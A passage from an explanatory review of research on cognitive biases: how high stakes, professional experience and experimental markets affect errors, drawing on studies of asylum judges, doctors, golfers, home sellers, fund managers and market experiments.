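| Real, high | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Hypothetical, low | 28% | 11% | 17 points |
| Hypothetical, high | 48% | 17% | 31 points |

With real money, the gap more than doubled when the stakes rose a hundredfold. Allais had predicted this, arguing that certainty is especially attractive when a sum is large compared with a person's wealth. But the low-stakes gap could hardly have exceeded 15 points, because only 15% of students chose the certain prize when it was worth less than a dollar. Many more people chose certainty when the sum was larger, so many more could be inconsistent.

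In both choices, hypothetical high stakes predicted the share of people taking the safer option under real high stakes better than real low stakes did. Gneezy and colleagues therefore recommend that, when the stakes are too large for researchers to pay, they ask about large imaginary sums as well as paying small real ones. But students underestimated their own caution, and people can misjudge themselves badly in other settings. In one study that Camerer and Hogarth cite, 31% of people said they would buy a product, but only 9% did when they had to pay.

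### Game shows and inheritances

Television game shows can offer far larger prizes than university experiments. In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant owns a closed case containing an unknown prize and learns which prizes it doesn't contain by opening other cases. After each round, a "banker" offers a guaranteed sum for the case. Thierry Post and colleagues (2008) studied contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, who often had tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake. Contestants took more risk after very bad or very good luck in earlier rounds, although in the simplest version of expected utility theory only the remaining prizes and the current offer should matter.

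This is good evidence that past expectations influence choices even when the sums are life-changing. It is less informative about whether that influence is weaker than it would be for small sums. As Enke and colleagues point out, studies of game shows generally find biases at high stakes without carefully comparing them with biases at ordinary stakes. Contestants are also unusual in having applied to gamble in front of an audience.

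Inheritances allow a better comparison, because the same person manages a small sum before a parent's death and often a much larger one afterwards. In *Stakes and mistakes*, Andersen, Mukherjee and Nielsen (2022) used Danish official records to follow tens of thousands of investors whose parents had died suddenly. The average heir received 481,000 kroner (about €64,500), and those in the top quarter received an average of nearly 1.6 million.

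The researchers looked at five investment mistakes, including holding too few different shares, paying high fees for index funds and the disposition effect. Over half of Danish investors, for example, owned only Danish shares, although these make up less than 1% of the world market. Each million kroner of inheritance reduced the proportion who did this by 0.7 percentage points. At that rate, an heir would need to inherit 87.6 million kroner to eliminate the bias, while 99% of Danes have less than about 6 million in financial wealth. The effect is therefore weak, though it may not stay constant over such a wide range.

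A simple comparison of rich and poor investors gives a very different impression. Among those with the least financial wealth, 88% held only Danish shares, compared with 16% of the wealthiest. But wealthy people also tend to have more education, and avoiding mistakes may have helped make them wealthy.

The effect of inheriting was small, and people probably learned even less about investing well than it suggests. Andersen and colleagues found that most of the change came from investments the parents had already owned. For example, an heir who receives foreign shares has a more diversified portfolio without having made any investment decision.

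Some of these "mistakes" may also be preferences, since a person might knowingly favour companies from her own country. Paying a high fee for an index fund when a cheaper equivalent exists is harder to defend, and inheritances had no detectable effect on those fees. In a separate study that Andersen and colleagues cite, investors showed stronger biases in their real accounts than in simulated ones. Earlier, Andersen and Nielsen (2011) found in *Participation Constraints in the Stock Market* that most Danish households that inherited sizeable windfalls didn't enter the stock market at all.

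### When more money makes people worse

In some tasks, people do worse when they have more to gain. Camerer and Hogarth describe a 1986 experiment in which participants saw 20 students' grades and predicted who had won honours. The experimenters gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Those who earned ten cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth recommend that researchers try to replicate such results. But a doctor or an investor might make the same mistake because a case seems too important to leave to a formula.

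Pressure can also disrupt skills people already have. Dan Ariely and colleagues (2009) offered people in rural India rewards of different sizes for games that tested memory, creativity and motor skill, such as repeating sequences and fitting pieces into a frame. Those who could win the most, a very large sum by local standards, generally performed worst. Camerer and Hogarth report that professional basketball players also make a smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season.

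The Nairobi experiment on cognitive biases provides little evidence that the pressure of a large reward harms performance. Students offered the large bonus did slightly worse on the two abstract problems, but chance could explain both differences. Pressure may do more harm when people have to perform quickly or from memory than when they have a written problem and plenty of time.

### What a cash bonus leaves out

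An important decision outside the laboratory often takes months. People can sleep on it, discover that their numbers don't add up and start again. The extra time should help most with errors that become obvious on checking, like the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Over several years, large rewards can also lead people to learn new skills. Camerer and Hogarth think incentives surely matter for this, and an hour-long experiment can't test it. A medical student may learn Bayes' theorem because her career depends on an exam, even though no bonus would have helped her invent it on the spot.

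People with a lot at stake can also pay for skills they lack. A company can hire a statistician to answer a difficult question about probabilities. An investor who doubts her own ability can instead stay out of the market. But people have to recognise that they lack the skill. The Nairobi students were confident in their wrong answers, and the large bonus barely changed how confident they were. Advice doesn't seem to have made much difference to the Danish heirs. Andersen and colleagues looked at estates with substantial accounts at large banks, which are the main source of financial advice in Denmark, and found that the effects of inheriting were about as small as in the full sample.

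Paying participants is a particularly poor way to simulate responsibility for other people's lives. A student who missed the bonus lost nothing she already had, but a doctor who misreads a test result may harm a patient and have to live with it. That responsibility might make the doctor more careful, or it might push her towards the choice that is easiest to defend afterwards. Experimenters can't ethically put patients at risk to find out which, so they have to look for evidence in records of real decisions.

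## Do the biases appear in consequential decisions made outside the laboratory?

Researchers have found several of the classic biases in the records of judges, doctors, athletes and investors who had a lot at stake. Most of the effects are small, often only a few percentage points, and at least in baseball they are largest when the decision is close. Unless chance determined which cases people faced, and in what order, an apparent bias in these records may come from differences between the cases, a problem that experiments avoid.

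### How to find a bias in a record

In a laboratory test of anchoring, the experimenter knows the anchor is irrelevant because she chose it. Researchers working from court or hospital files usually can't tell whether any single decision was wrong, but they can test whether decisions vary with something that should make no difference, such as what the judge decided in the previous case.

This works only if the feature is unrelated to the merits of the case. If a clerk schedules the weakest claims for the end of the day, judges will reject more claims in the afternoon even if they are unbiased. Researchers therefore look for cases where chance or an administrative rule determined the feature. They also check that the cases are alike in everything else on file, and that the effect is absent where a bias wouldn't produce one.

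### Asylum judges and the previous case

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, applied this method to US asylum judges and to people in two other occupations. A judge prone to the gambler's fallacy expects strong and weak claims to alternate, so after granting asylum she expects the next claim to be weak before she has looked at it. If the evidence is unclear, this expectation may decide the case, and her decisions will then alternate more often than they should.

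American immigration courts are well suited to this test because they assign cases to judges at random, and each judge hears them in the order they arrived. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) report in slides on the same research that, across all 150,357 decisions, judges were only half a percentage point less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

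The effect was 3.3 percentage points in a narrower sample. This sample excluded judges who nearly always decided the same way, and included only pairs of same-day cases in which both applicants, or neither, were claiming asylum as a defence against deportation. In that sample, judges who had granted the last two claims were 5.5 points less likely to grant the next than judges who had denied the last two.

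Some of this narrowing follows from the theory. A judge who rejects almost everyone will reject the next applicant whatever she expects, so her record provides little evidence of bias. But the 3.3-point figure comes from only 16% of the decisions and doesn't describe the asylum system as a whole.

A draft by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) explains how to convert such a gap into a number of changed decisions. Suppose judges grant 30% of claims overall, which is the average in the full data, and are 3.3 points less likely to do so after a grant. They must then grant about 27.7% of claims after a grant and 31.0% after a denial. If they would have granted 30% in both situations without the bias, the share of decisions it changes is

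0.30 × 2.3% + 0.70 × 1.0% ≈ 1.4%

Behavioral Scientist's *Does the Gambler's Fallacy Appear in Real-World, High-Stakes Decision Making* gives a similar figure of 1.6%, but says judges turned down all of these cases because of the bias. On this calculation, however, half of the changed decisions are extra grants. The bias therefore leaves the overall grant rate the same, but some applicants are deported because of who was ahead of them in the queue.

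Differences between the cases don't seem to explain the pattern, since the claims that followed a grant were, if anything, slightly stronger on the measures in the files. Judges might instead be trying to keep to a personal quota, but the previous decision still mattered after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the share of recent claims each judge had granted.

A contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak because the one before it was unusually strong, could also explain the pattern. Judges would then have been harsher after a very strong claim, even after adjusting for their decision on it, but they weren't. In the working-paper version, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) still acknowledge that they can't completely rule out contrast effects across their three settings.

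Experience reduced the effect from 4.8 points to 1.6. This is surprising, because asylum judges rarely find out whether they were right. Experienced judges may be better at assessing the evidence in a file. A judge who learns more from the evidence relies less on her expectations, so her decisions can improve even if she still believes that strong and weak claims alternate.

### Baseball umpires and loan officers

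When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike or a ball depending on whether it crossed a defined zone. Cameras record where the pitch went, so researchers know which calls were mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the pitch immediately before it a strike. The effect was 3.5 percentage points for pitches within an inch and a half of the zone's edge and 0.2 for obvious ones.

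Umpires' tendency to alternate calls was slightly stronger when the previous call had been obvious, which would have left them with nothing to make up for. This makes it less likely that they alternate out of fairness, following a doubtful call against a team with a generous one.

The evidence from loan officers is closer to a laboratory experiment. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper had experienced officers in India assess old applications, six at a time in random order. The officers knew their decisions would not affect real loans. One group earned 20 rupees for every approval, whether or not the borrower had repaid, and nothing for a rejection. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one.

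Other officers earned more for approving good loans than bad ones, and some lost 100 rupees for approving a bad one. The effect was close to zero in both groups, although the estimate for officers who could lose money is imprecise. The 23-point effect that Behavioral Scientist reports for loan officers in general applies only to those who had moderate approval rates and earned the same for good and bad loans. These officers had no financial reason to read the files, so their results are a poor guide to how officers behave when their mistakes are costly.

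Alternating wasn't clearly an error in this experiment, because each set of six loans contained four good ones and two bad ones, though nobody told the officers. After a good loan, three of the other five were good, so the next had a 60% chance of being good. After a bad loan, the chance was 80%. Chen and colleagues reply that officers who had worked this out would have alternated most when accuracy paid best, but the officers alternated least then. That is a good answer, but the example shows how easily the order of cases can make a supposed fallacy partly correct.

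### The parole judges' meal breaks

The order of cases is central to the dispute over a much more famous study. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The judges ruled in prisoners' favor about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. The rate returned to about 65% after the judges stopped to eat. Many people concluded that hungry or tired judges keep prisoners in jail.

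Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases wasn't random. The parole board tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before taking a break, and within each prison, those without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. The case order would therefore make judges seem harsher before each break and more lenient once the next prison's represented prisoners came in, even if hunger had no effect.

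Danziger and colleagues responded that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account. The gap between 35% and 15% is also too small to produce a fall from 65% to nearly zero by itself.

Andreas Glöckner identified another problem in 2016. Favourable rulings averaged about 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones about 5.2, and the judges decided when to take breaks. A judge who sees that the next case will be long may have lunch first, so the last cases before a break will mostly be short ones, which tend to be rejections. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce part of the decline in favourable rulings, and he concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of hunger.

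Hunger may still affect judges despite these criticisms. But an effect of 65 percentage points would mean that lunch mattered more than nearly anything in a prisoner's file, while even the selected asylum cases showed effects of only 3 to 6 points. A convincing test would require prisoners to appear in random order, on a timetable that the judges couldn't change.

### Patients whose notes mention heart failure

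Most research on doctors' biases has used written cases, but large sets of patient records now allow researchers to study decisions about real patients. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits to American veterans' hospitals by people with heart failure who were short of breath. Either heart failure or a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs, can cause breathlessness. A nurse records the reason for the visit before the doctor arrives, and in 4.1% of visits this note mentioned heart failure as well as the breathlessness.

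Doctors tested 8.8% of these patients for an embolism, compared with 13.4% of the others, after adjusting for differences in their health. When doctors ordered the test, it came about 15 minutes later than for the others. Yet after 30 days, about the same share of each group had been diagnosed with an embolism (1.2% and 1.1%). The note therefore seems to have made doctors less likely to test without being related to the patient's risk.

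Based on the confidence interval, patients whose notes mentioned heart failure could have had about a fifth less risk than the others. But doctors tested these patients about a third less often, so even that difference in risk wouldn't fully justify the gap in testing if testing should be proportional to risk.

Ly and colleagues acknowledge that the note may not have been the cause. Patients who told the nurse about their heart failure probably told the doctor too, and nurses may have known things that weren't in the records. The evidence of harm is also weak. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure were diagnosed with embolism less often during the emergency visit, but their unadjusted rate of 0.05% amounts to only about two patients in about 4,400 visits. Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays led to other harm.

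### Heart patients who have just turned 80

Left-digit bias is the tendency to judge a number by its first digit, which is why shops charge $4.99 instead of $5. A doctor with this bias might see a patient of 80 as much older than one of 79, although a person's arteries change little on their 80th birthday. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) compared Americans who had heart attacks in the two weeks before and after that birthday. Surgeons performed a bypass on 7.0% of the patients who were still 79 and 5.3% of those who had turned 80. There was no such drop at the birthdays from 77 to 79 or from 81 to 83.

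The comparison with other birthdays is good evidence that turning 80 matters in some way, but there were 5,036 patients in the two weeks after the birthday and only 4,426 in the two weeks before, a much larger difference than chance would produce. If none of the additional patients would ever have had the operation, they alone would have reduced the rate from 7.0% to about 6.1%. They wouldn't explain the rest of the drop, because the number of operations itself fell from 308 to 265. The two groups were also similar in the characteristics that Olenski and colleagues checked.

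Within 30 days, 19.8% of those who had turned 80 died, compared with 17.7% of those who hadn't. Missed bypass operations can explain at most 1.7 points of this 2.1-point difference, even if every patient who missed one because they had turned 80 died and surgery would have saved them all. The rest must come from chance, other differences in treatment or differences between the patients. Emery (2020) reports that the difference in deaths had faded after a year, and that the researchers hadn't checked whether patients who missed surgery received a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open.

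### Deliveries after a complication

In a 2021 study of 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two American hospitals, Manasvini Singh examined whether a complication in one delivery affected how the physician's next patient gave birth. According to UMass Amherst, physicians switched methods slightly more often after a complication. When a caesarean had gone badly, the chance that the next patient delivered vaginally rose by between 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. When a vaginal delivery had gone badly, the chance of a caesarean for the next patient rose by between 0.1 and 1.1 points.

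Li and Colby (2021) point out in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* that only the most recent delivery influenced the next one, and that this influence disappeared if the two were more than 72 hours apart. A physician who had learned something useful about caesareans would presumably still know it after three days, so the effect looks more like the result of a vivid memory than of learning. The result held after Singh adjusted for fatigue and the number of patients, and across 2,560 versions of her statistical model. Mothers and babies did slightly worse after a switch.

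Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021) repeats Singh's estimate of about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries per hospital each year. These numbers seem too high because the estimate appears to apply the largest effects, 1.1% and 2.4%, to every delivery, although they can affect only deliveries that follow a complication. The two hospitals averaged about 2,060 deliveries a year over the 21 years of data, and those percentages of 2,060 are 23 and 49.

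More experienced physicians switched methods more often, whereas more experienced asylum judges were less influenced by their previous decision. Physicians get quick feedback, but a single bad outcome is weak evidence of which method will suit the next patient, so a physician who reacts strongly to each result can keep making the same mistake throughout a career.

### Professional golfers' putts

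Par is the number of strokes a good golfer should need to finish a hole, and finishing in one fewer is called a birdie. The result of a tournament depends only on the total number of strokes, so a putt for par is worth as much as an equally difficult putt for a birdie. But a golfer who thinks of par as the normal result will see a missed par putt as a loss and a missed birdie putt as a gain that didn't happen. If he is loss-averse, he will try harder on the par putt.

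Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse*, found that professional golfers sank par putts about three percentage points more often than comparable birdie putts. Their 2009 draft describes the data as over 2.5 million putts with precise laser measurements of the ball's position, and reports the bias even in the best players, including Woods. A golfer putting for par has often just missed a birdie putt on the same green and seen how the ball rolls, but the gap remained after Pope and Schweitzer adjusted for earlier putts.

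Golfers also tended to leave their birdie putts short of the hole, where they had no chance of going in. Prospect theory, the account of choice that introduced loss aversion, predicts this kind of caution when people think they are ahead.

These golfers had years of practice, large prizes and immediate feedback on every putt, all of which are supposed to remove a bias. But the feedback doesn't reveal the bias. If a player sinks 53% of his par putts and 50% of equally difficult birdie putts, he would need records of more than 4,000 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

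The gap was less than half as large in the fourth round of a tournament as in the first. Pope and Schweitzer suggest that by then golfers compare themselves with their rivals as well as with par. The golfers have also had three days to learn the greens, which might especially help with longer first putts, which are often for birdie.

*Loss Aversion in Professional Golf* (Elmore and Urbaczewski, 2021) examines two US Open holes whose par changed. Since 2000, the organisers have labelled one hole at Pebble Beach and one at Oakmont a par 4 instead of a par 5, without fundamentally altering either hole. A player who takes five strokes is now one over par, though the five strokes add the same amount to the player's total. Elmore and Urbaczewski found significant loss-averse behaviour based on the label alone. Because the old and new labels apply to different years, the result depends on separating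 the label's effect from changes in players and equipment.

*Reference Points, Prospect Theory, and Momentum on the PGA Tour* tests whether golfers also judge themselves against par for recent holes, the round and the whole tournament. Players who were ahead of par by any of these measures tended to do worse afterwards, as prospect theory predicts. This effect was stronger than any "hot hand", the tendency for good play to continue.

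### Home sellers and fund managers

Loss aversion should also affect people who sell a home for less than they paid. Without it, two identical flats should sell for the same amount even if one owner bought hers at the top of the market, because a home's price depends on what buyers will pay now. David Genesove and Christopher Mayer tested this in *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior* (2001), using records of flats in central Boston in the 1990s, after prices there had fallen sharply.

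Owners who faced a loss raised their asking price by 25% to 35% of the gap between what they had paid and what the flat would probably fetch. An owner who had paid $250,000 for a flat now worth $200,000 would ask for $12,500 to $17,500 more than an owner who had bought the same flat cheaply. She would probably wait longer for a buyer, but she would sell for $1,500 to $9,000 more.

The ranges are wide partly because it is hard to tell why someone paid a high price for a flat. The buyer may have overpaid, or the flat may have a good view that isn't in the records but still makes it worth more. It also isn't clear that these sellers made a mistake, because holding out brought in some money. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the wait cost them. The effect on asking prices was about half as large among investors as among people who lived in their flats, so professional detachment seems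 to have reduced the bias without removing it.

Fund managers offer a rare chance to compare the same experts on two similar tasks, buying and selling. Klakow Akepanidtaworn and colleagues (2023), in *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, studied 783 institutional portfolios worth $573 million on average. They compared each purchase or sale with the same type of trade in a randomly chosen share that the portfolio already held. The purchases beat this benchmark by more than a percentage point over the following year, but the sales did worse than random selling by most of a percentage point.

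The managers clearly had skill, so a lack of expertise can't explain their poor selling decisions. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think that managers focus mostly on finding shares to buy and treat selling mainly as a way to raise cash. They were especially likely to sell shares with very good or very bad returns. They sold better on days when companies announced their earnings, when they had a reason to study what they already owned. Feedback may matter too, since managers watch the shares they have bought but can easily forget the ones they have sold.

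### Are the effects as large as in the laboratory?

Few of these effects can be compared directly with laboratory results, because the tasks and measures differ. The table gives the size of some of the effects in percentage points and as a share of the usual rate.

| Decision | What should not have mattered | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting asylum (selected cases) | The judge granted the previous claim | −3.3 | About −11% |
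| Calling a strike (consecutive pitches) | The umpire called the last pitch a strike | −1.5 | About −5% |
| Testing for an embolism | The nurse's note mentioned heart failure | −4.6 | −34% |
| Performing a bypass | The patient had just turned 80 | −1.7 | −24% |
| Caesarean delivery | The last vaginal delivery had complications | +0.1 to +1.1 | Up to +3.6% |

In the disease problem, by contrast, a change of wording moved citizens' choices by 35 points. Part of this difference arises because only 7% of patients receive the operation, so its rate can't fall by 35 points. A fall of 1.7 points is a quarter of all such operations.

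Experimenters also choose problems in which people are unsure, whereas the records include many routine cases that nobody would get wrong. For the umpires, the previous call had about 15 times as much effect on pitches near the edge of the zone as on obvious ones. An experiment that used only pitches near the edge would therefore find a strong bias, even though that bias would change few calls in an actual game. The laboratory estimate could be right for close decisions but too high for the average one.

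Publication bias may also make these effects look more common than they are, because a researcher can search court or hospital records for dozens of irrelevant features and publish only the one that seems to matter. Checks such as Olenski and colleagues' comparisons at other birthdays help show that a particular result isn't a coincidence, but they don't show how many other searches found nothing.

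### Levitt and List's doubts and Camerer's reply

The economists Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that laboratory results can be a misleading guide to behaviour elsewhere. Their paper, *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, was mainly about generosity and fairness. People in an experiment know a researcher is watching, so they may give away more money than they would in private. Levitt and List also cited the unfamiliar context, the small stakes and the way participants are selected as reasons that behaviour in the laboratory may differ.

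Being watched is less of a problem for research on judgment than for research on generosity. A student who wants to impress the experimenter can give more, but she can't solve the mammography problem just by wanting to look clever. But the objections about context, stakes and selection apply equally to both kinds of research.

Colin Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015) that Levitt and List had misunderstood what most experiments are for. He argued that a researcher studying how incentives or rules affect behaviour in general needn't have a particular workplace in mind. Criticising an experiment for not resembling "the field" made little sense to him, because a car showroom and a hospital don't resemble each other either. Experimenters can vary stakes or experience if someone suspects that they matter.

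Camerer also reviewed studies in which the laboratory task closely matched the field setting, and found no replicated case in which the laboratory results failed to carry over to the main features of the field data. List's 2006 study of sports card dealers is one of the best-known apparent failures. It found that dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, but that they did this much more in an experiment than in the actual market. Camerer re-analysed the data and argued that the evidence for a difference was weaker than List had claimed.

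Camerer disagrees with Levitt and List less than it seems, because his claim concerns experiments designed to match a particular setting, and the disease problem and the wheel of fortune weren't. The field studies support Camerer on the direction of several effects, including loss aversion in golfers and home sellers. But Levitt and List are right to be cautious about the size of the effects, since paying the Indian loan officers for accuracy brought an 8-point effect close to zero. To measure how much a bias shrinks at work, researchers would need to test the same people on closely matched tasks in the laboratory and on the job, which they have rarely done.

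## Do experimental markets cancel the errors of the people who trade in them?

Researchers who study real markets rarely know what a share or a flat was worth, so they can't easily tell whether traders' biases made its price wrong. In an experimental market, the researcher decides what an asset will pay and how likely each payment is, so she can compare the price with the correct value. In these experiments, trading has greatly reduced some biases, barely changed others and sometimes made a bias worse.

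### How a market could correct a mistake

Economists have several reasons to expect a market price to be more accurate than the average trader. Each depends on a different assumption.

The simplest argument that markets cancel errors is that the errors average out. If some traders overestimate a share's value and others underestimate it by similar amounts, the average can be right even if every individual estimate is wrong. This assumes that errors are random, but Camerer (1990) points out in *Do Markets Correct Biases in Probability Judgment?* that biases are not. If a thousand people all give the hit rate as their answer to the mammography problem, their average is the same wrong answer, 80%.

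Traders who know the right answer may also bet more than those who don't. Take an invented example in which an asset pays $1 if a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Suppose that 60% of traders put the chance at 80% and the other 40% give the correct answer of about 8%. Suppose also that the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much each person stakes. If everyone stakes the same amount, the price implies a probability of

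0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 8% ≈ 51%

If each correct trader stakes three times as much as each biased one, it falls to

(0.60 × 1 × 80% + 0.40 × 3 × 8%) / (0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 3) = 32%

That is a large improvement, but the price is still four times too high. It would fall below 10% only if each correct trader staked more than 50 times as much as each biased one. The argument also depends on the correct traders being more confident than the biased ones. If the biased traders are more confident and stake three times as much, the price rises to about 67%.

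Milton Friedman also argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from their correct level must tend to buy high and sell low, so they lose money and eventually leave the market. This process could correct prices even if all traders were equally confident, but it may take a long time. If the biased traders' money in the invented example shrank by a tenth each round relative to the others', the correct traders would need about 10 rounds to reach three-to-one stakes and 38 to bring the price below 10%.

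Friedman's argument assumes that biased traders lose money and that new biased traders don't replace them. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, object that biased investors may take bigger risks, earn higher average returns and so stay in the market. They also doubt that the argument applies outside finance, since nothing forces shoppers with inconsistent preferences to stop shopping.

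In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed that a market's rules can partly substitute for the rationality of its traders. They replaced people with computer programs that made random offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can both make offers at any time. The only restriction was that no program could trade at a loss. Fehr and Tyran report that, under some conditions, such markets still reach the distribution of goods that economic theory predicts for rational traders.

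Enforcing the ban on losses requires knowing what the good is worth to each trader. A program for which a good is worth $10 can't bid $11. But a person who mistakenly thinks an 8-cent asset is worth 80 cents can bid 70 cents without expecting a loss, so the ban wouldn't stop her. Gode and Sunder's result is therefore good evidence that traders can do without clever strategies, but it gives little support to the idea that their beliefs needn't be correct.

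### Do the people who are right bet more?

*Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers recruited 2,153 people online and gave each 15 problems that people often get wrong, including a base-rate problem and versions of the card puzzle and the Cognitive Reflection Test. On average, 28% of answers were correct.

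After each problem, most participants joined a group of ten and decided how strongly to back their own answer. The groups came in three kinds:

- **Betting market.** Each person could bet up to 100 points on their answer. Those who were right shared all the points bet, in proportion to their stakes. The price of the correct answer was the share of points bet on it.
- **Auction.** Each person bid for the right to earn 100 points if their answer was correct, and the five highest bidders won. The researchers measured how many of the winners were right.
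- **Committee.** Each person could cast up to 100 votes for their answer, and everyone earned more when a larger share of the votes went to the correct one.

If everybody bets the same amount, the price of the correct answer equals the proportion of people who got it right. Any difference between the price and that proportion comes from self-selection, meaning that some people chose to bet more than others.

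Across all the problems, people who were right backed their answers more strongly. In the betting market they staked an average of 64.8 points, compared with 47.4 for those who were wrong. This difference helps only a little, since a ratio of about 1.4 to 1 would lower the price in the invented mammography market from 51% to about 46%.

The effects differed greatly between biases, which the averages don't show. All three kinds of group greatly reduced errors about compound growth, such as underestimating how quickly interest builds up on savings, and errors in problems that require several steps of reasoning about what a player should do. But they barely affected base-rate neglect or correlation neglect, the mistake of treating repeated information as if it were independent, as when someone counts two newspapers that relied on the same source as two pieces of evidence.

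Self-selection made the winner's curse worse. In Enke and colleagues' experiment, people who bid badly on a winner's curse problem tended to back their answers slightly more than people who bid well. In a typical problem of this kind, a company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and she accepts any bid that exceeds it. The best bid is zero. A bid of $60 looks sensible because the company is worth $75 to the buyer on average, but the buyer loses an average of $15 when the bid is accepted. The owner accepts $60 only if the company is worth less than that to her, so the companies she sells at that price are worth an average of $30 to her and $45 to the buyer.

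### Confidence and performance

Enke, Graeber and Oprea had predicted that these differences would depend on how confidence and performance were related. They asked another 334 participants how likely each of their answers was to be right, and calculated the correlation between confidence and correctness for each problem. A positive correlation means that people who are right tend to be more confident than people who are wrong, a negative correlation means the opposite, and a correlation of zero means that confidence does not help predict who is right.

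This confidence-performance correlation ranged from 0.39 for the gambler's fallacy to −0.13 for a problem about regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It was negative in six of the 15 problems, but clearly different from zero in only two of them.

The correlation predicted well which errors would shrink. Across the 15 problems, it had a correlation of 0.76 with the average improvement in the groups. In a separate set of experiments, where the same people both stated their confidence and bet on their answers, the figure was 0.93. This is partly to be expected, since people who say they are confident naturally bet more. But it means a researcher can add one question about confidence to an ordinary experiment and use the answers to estimate how much self-selection would reduce a bias.

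Average overconfidence was a much poorer guide, with only a weak relationship to how much the groups improved on individual answers. Participants were overconfident on all 15 problems, but a market can do well even if all its traders overrate themselves, provided that those who are wrong still bet less than those who are right. If everyone in an auction raises their bid by ten points, for instance, the same people win.

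Enke and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to recognise their errors when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. Someone who works out thirty years of compound interest in her head probably knows that she is guessing, whereas a person who sees the same claim in two newspapers may never suspect a problem. In the correlation-neglect problem, about half of all participants gave the same answer, and confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. However, only nine of the problems allowed enough different answers to test this explanation, and the results were mixed.

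Researchers tend to overestimate the effect of self-selection, as they did the effect of large bonuses in the Nairobi experiment. When 38 people, mostly behavioural and experimental economists, predicted the auction results for seven of the problems, they generally expected the auctions to reduce errors more than they did. They also expected less variation among the biases than there was.

Unlike traders in a real market, participants made one choice per problem and couldn't watch the price, learn from losses or switch to somebody else's answer. These opportunities might have corrected more errors. Self-selection can also improve a market without helping the people who leave it. Someone who needs insurance but doesn't understand it may decide not to buy any, which removes her mistake from the market but leaves her uninsured.

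### Base rates in asset markets

In experimental asset markets, people can watch prices and trade repeatedly, so they have more chances to correct one another. Camerer (1987), in *Do Biases in Probability Judgment Matter in Markets?*, used such markets to test whether errors in applying Bayes' theorem affect prices. He focused on exact representativeness, the tendency to overestimate how likely a small sample is to match its population exactly.

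For example, suppose that cage X holds one red ball and two black ones, cage Y holds two red and one black, and there is a 60% chance that the experimenter has chosen X. She draws three balls, replacing each before the next draw, and gets one red and two black. This result is twice as likely from X as from Y, so the odds in favour of X rise from 6:4 to 12:4, a probability of 75%. But the sample has the same mix of colours as X, so people with the bias estimate a higher probability and will pay more for an asset that pays out if the cage is X.

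Camerer found that prices were fairly close to what Bayes' theorem implied. They showed a small error in the direction of the bias, and this error shrank as traders gained experience. Fehr and Tyran cite the same work as evidence that failures to follow Bayes' theorem are very robust to learning in markets. The two descriptions differ mainly in emphasis, since a bias can shrink with experience without disappearing.

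Prices can be much further off if the biased traders value the asset most. In the invented example, the biased traders think the asset that pays $1 if the woman has cancer is worth 80 cents, so the correct traders sell them everything they have. If nobody can sell an asset they don't own, the correct traders then have nothing left to sell, and the biased traders can bid the price up towards 80 cents.

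If the asset instead pays $1 when she *doesn't* have cancer, the biased traders value it at 20 cents and the correct traders at 92. The correct traders therefore buy it, and competition among them bids the price up to about 92 cents, its correct value. The price in the earlier market was very wrong, even though the traders and their bias were the same.

If both assets existed, a trader could profit without knowing Bayes' theorem. She would sell one of each for a total of $1.72, knowing that exactly one of them would pay $1. But she would have to sell assets she didn't own, which is often difficult in real markets too.

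Moser, Ganguly and Kagel (1994), in *The effects of biases in probability judgments on market prices*, tested this reasoning by changing which traders stood to gain most from holding the asset. Prices were biased when the biased traders valued the asset most. The results were less clear when the unbiased traders valued it most, so even then an accurate price wasn't guaranteed.

The same researchers later found that the wording of the problem also mattered. In *Do Asset Market Prices Reflect Traders' Judgment Biases?* (Ganguly, Kagel and Moser, 2000), some traders read a base-rate problem as a story and others saw the same problem with balls and bingo cages. Both groups neglected the base rate, but the bias was stronger with the story. With the story, prices also closely followed the beliefs of the traders who valued the asset most, so prices were strongly biased when those traders were. Prices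 followed the highest valuations much less closely with the balls and cages, and were closer to the biased value only when most traders were biased.

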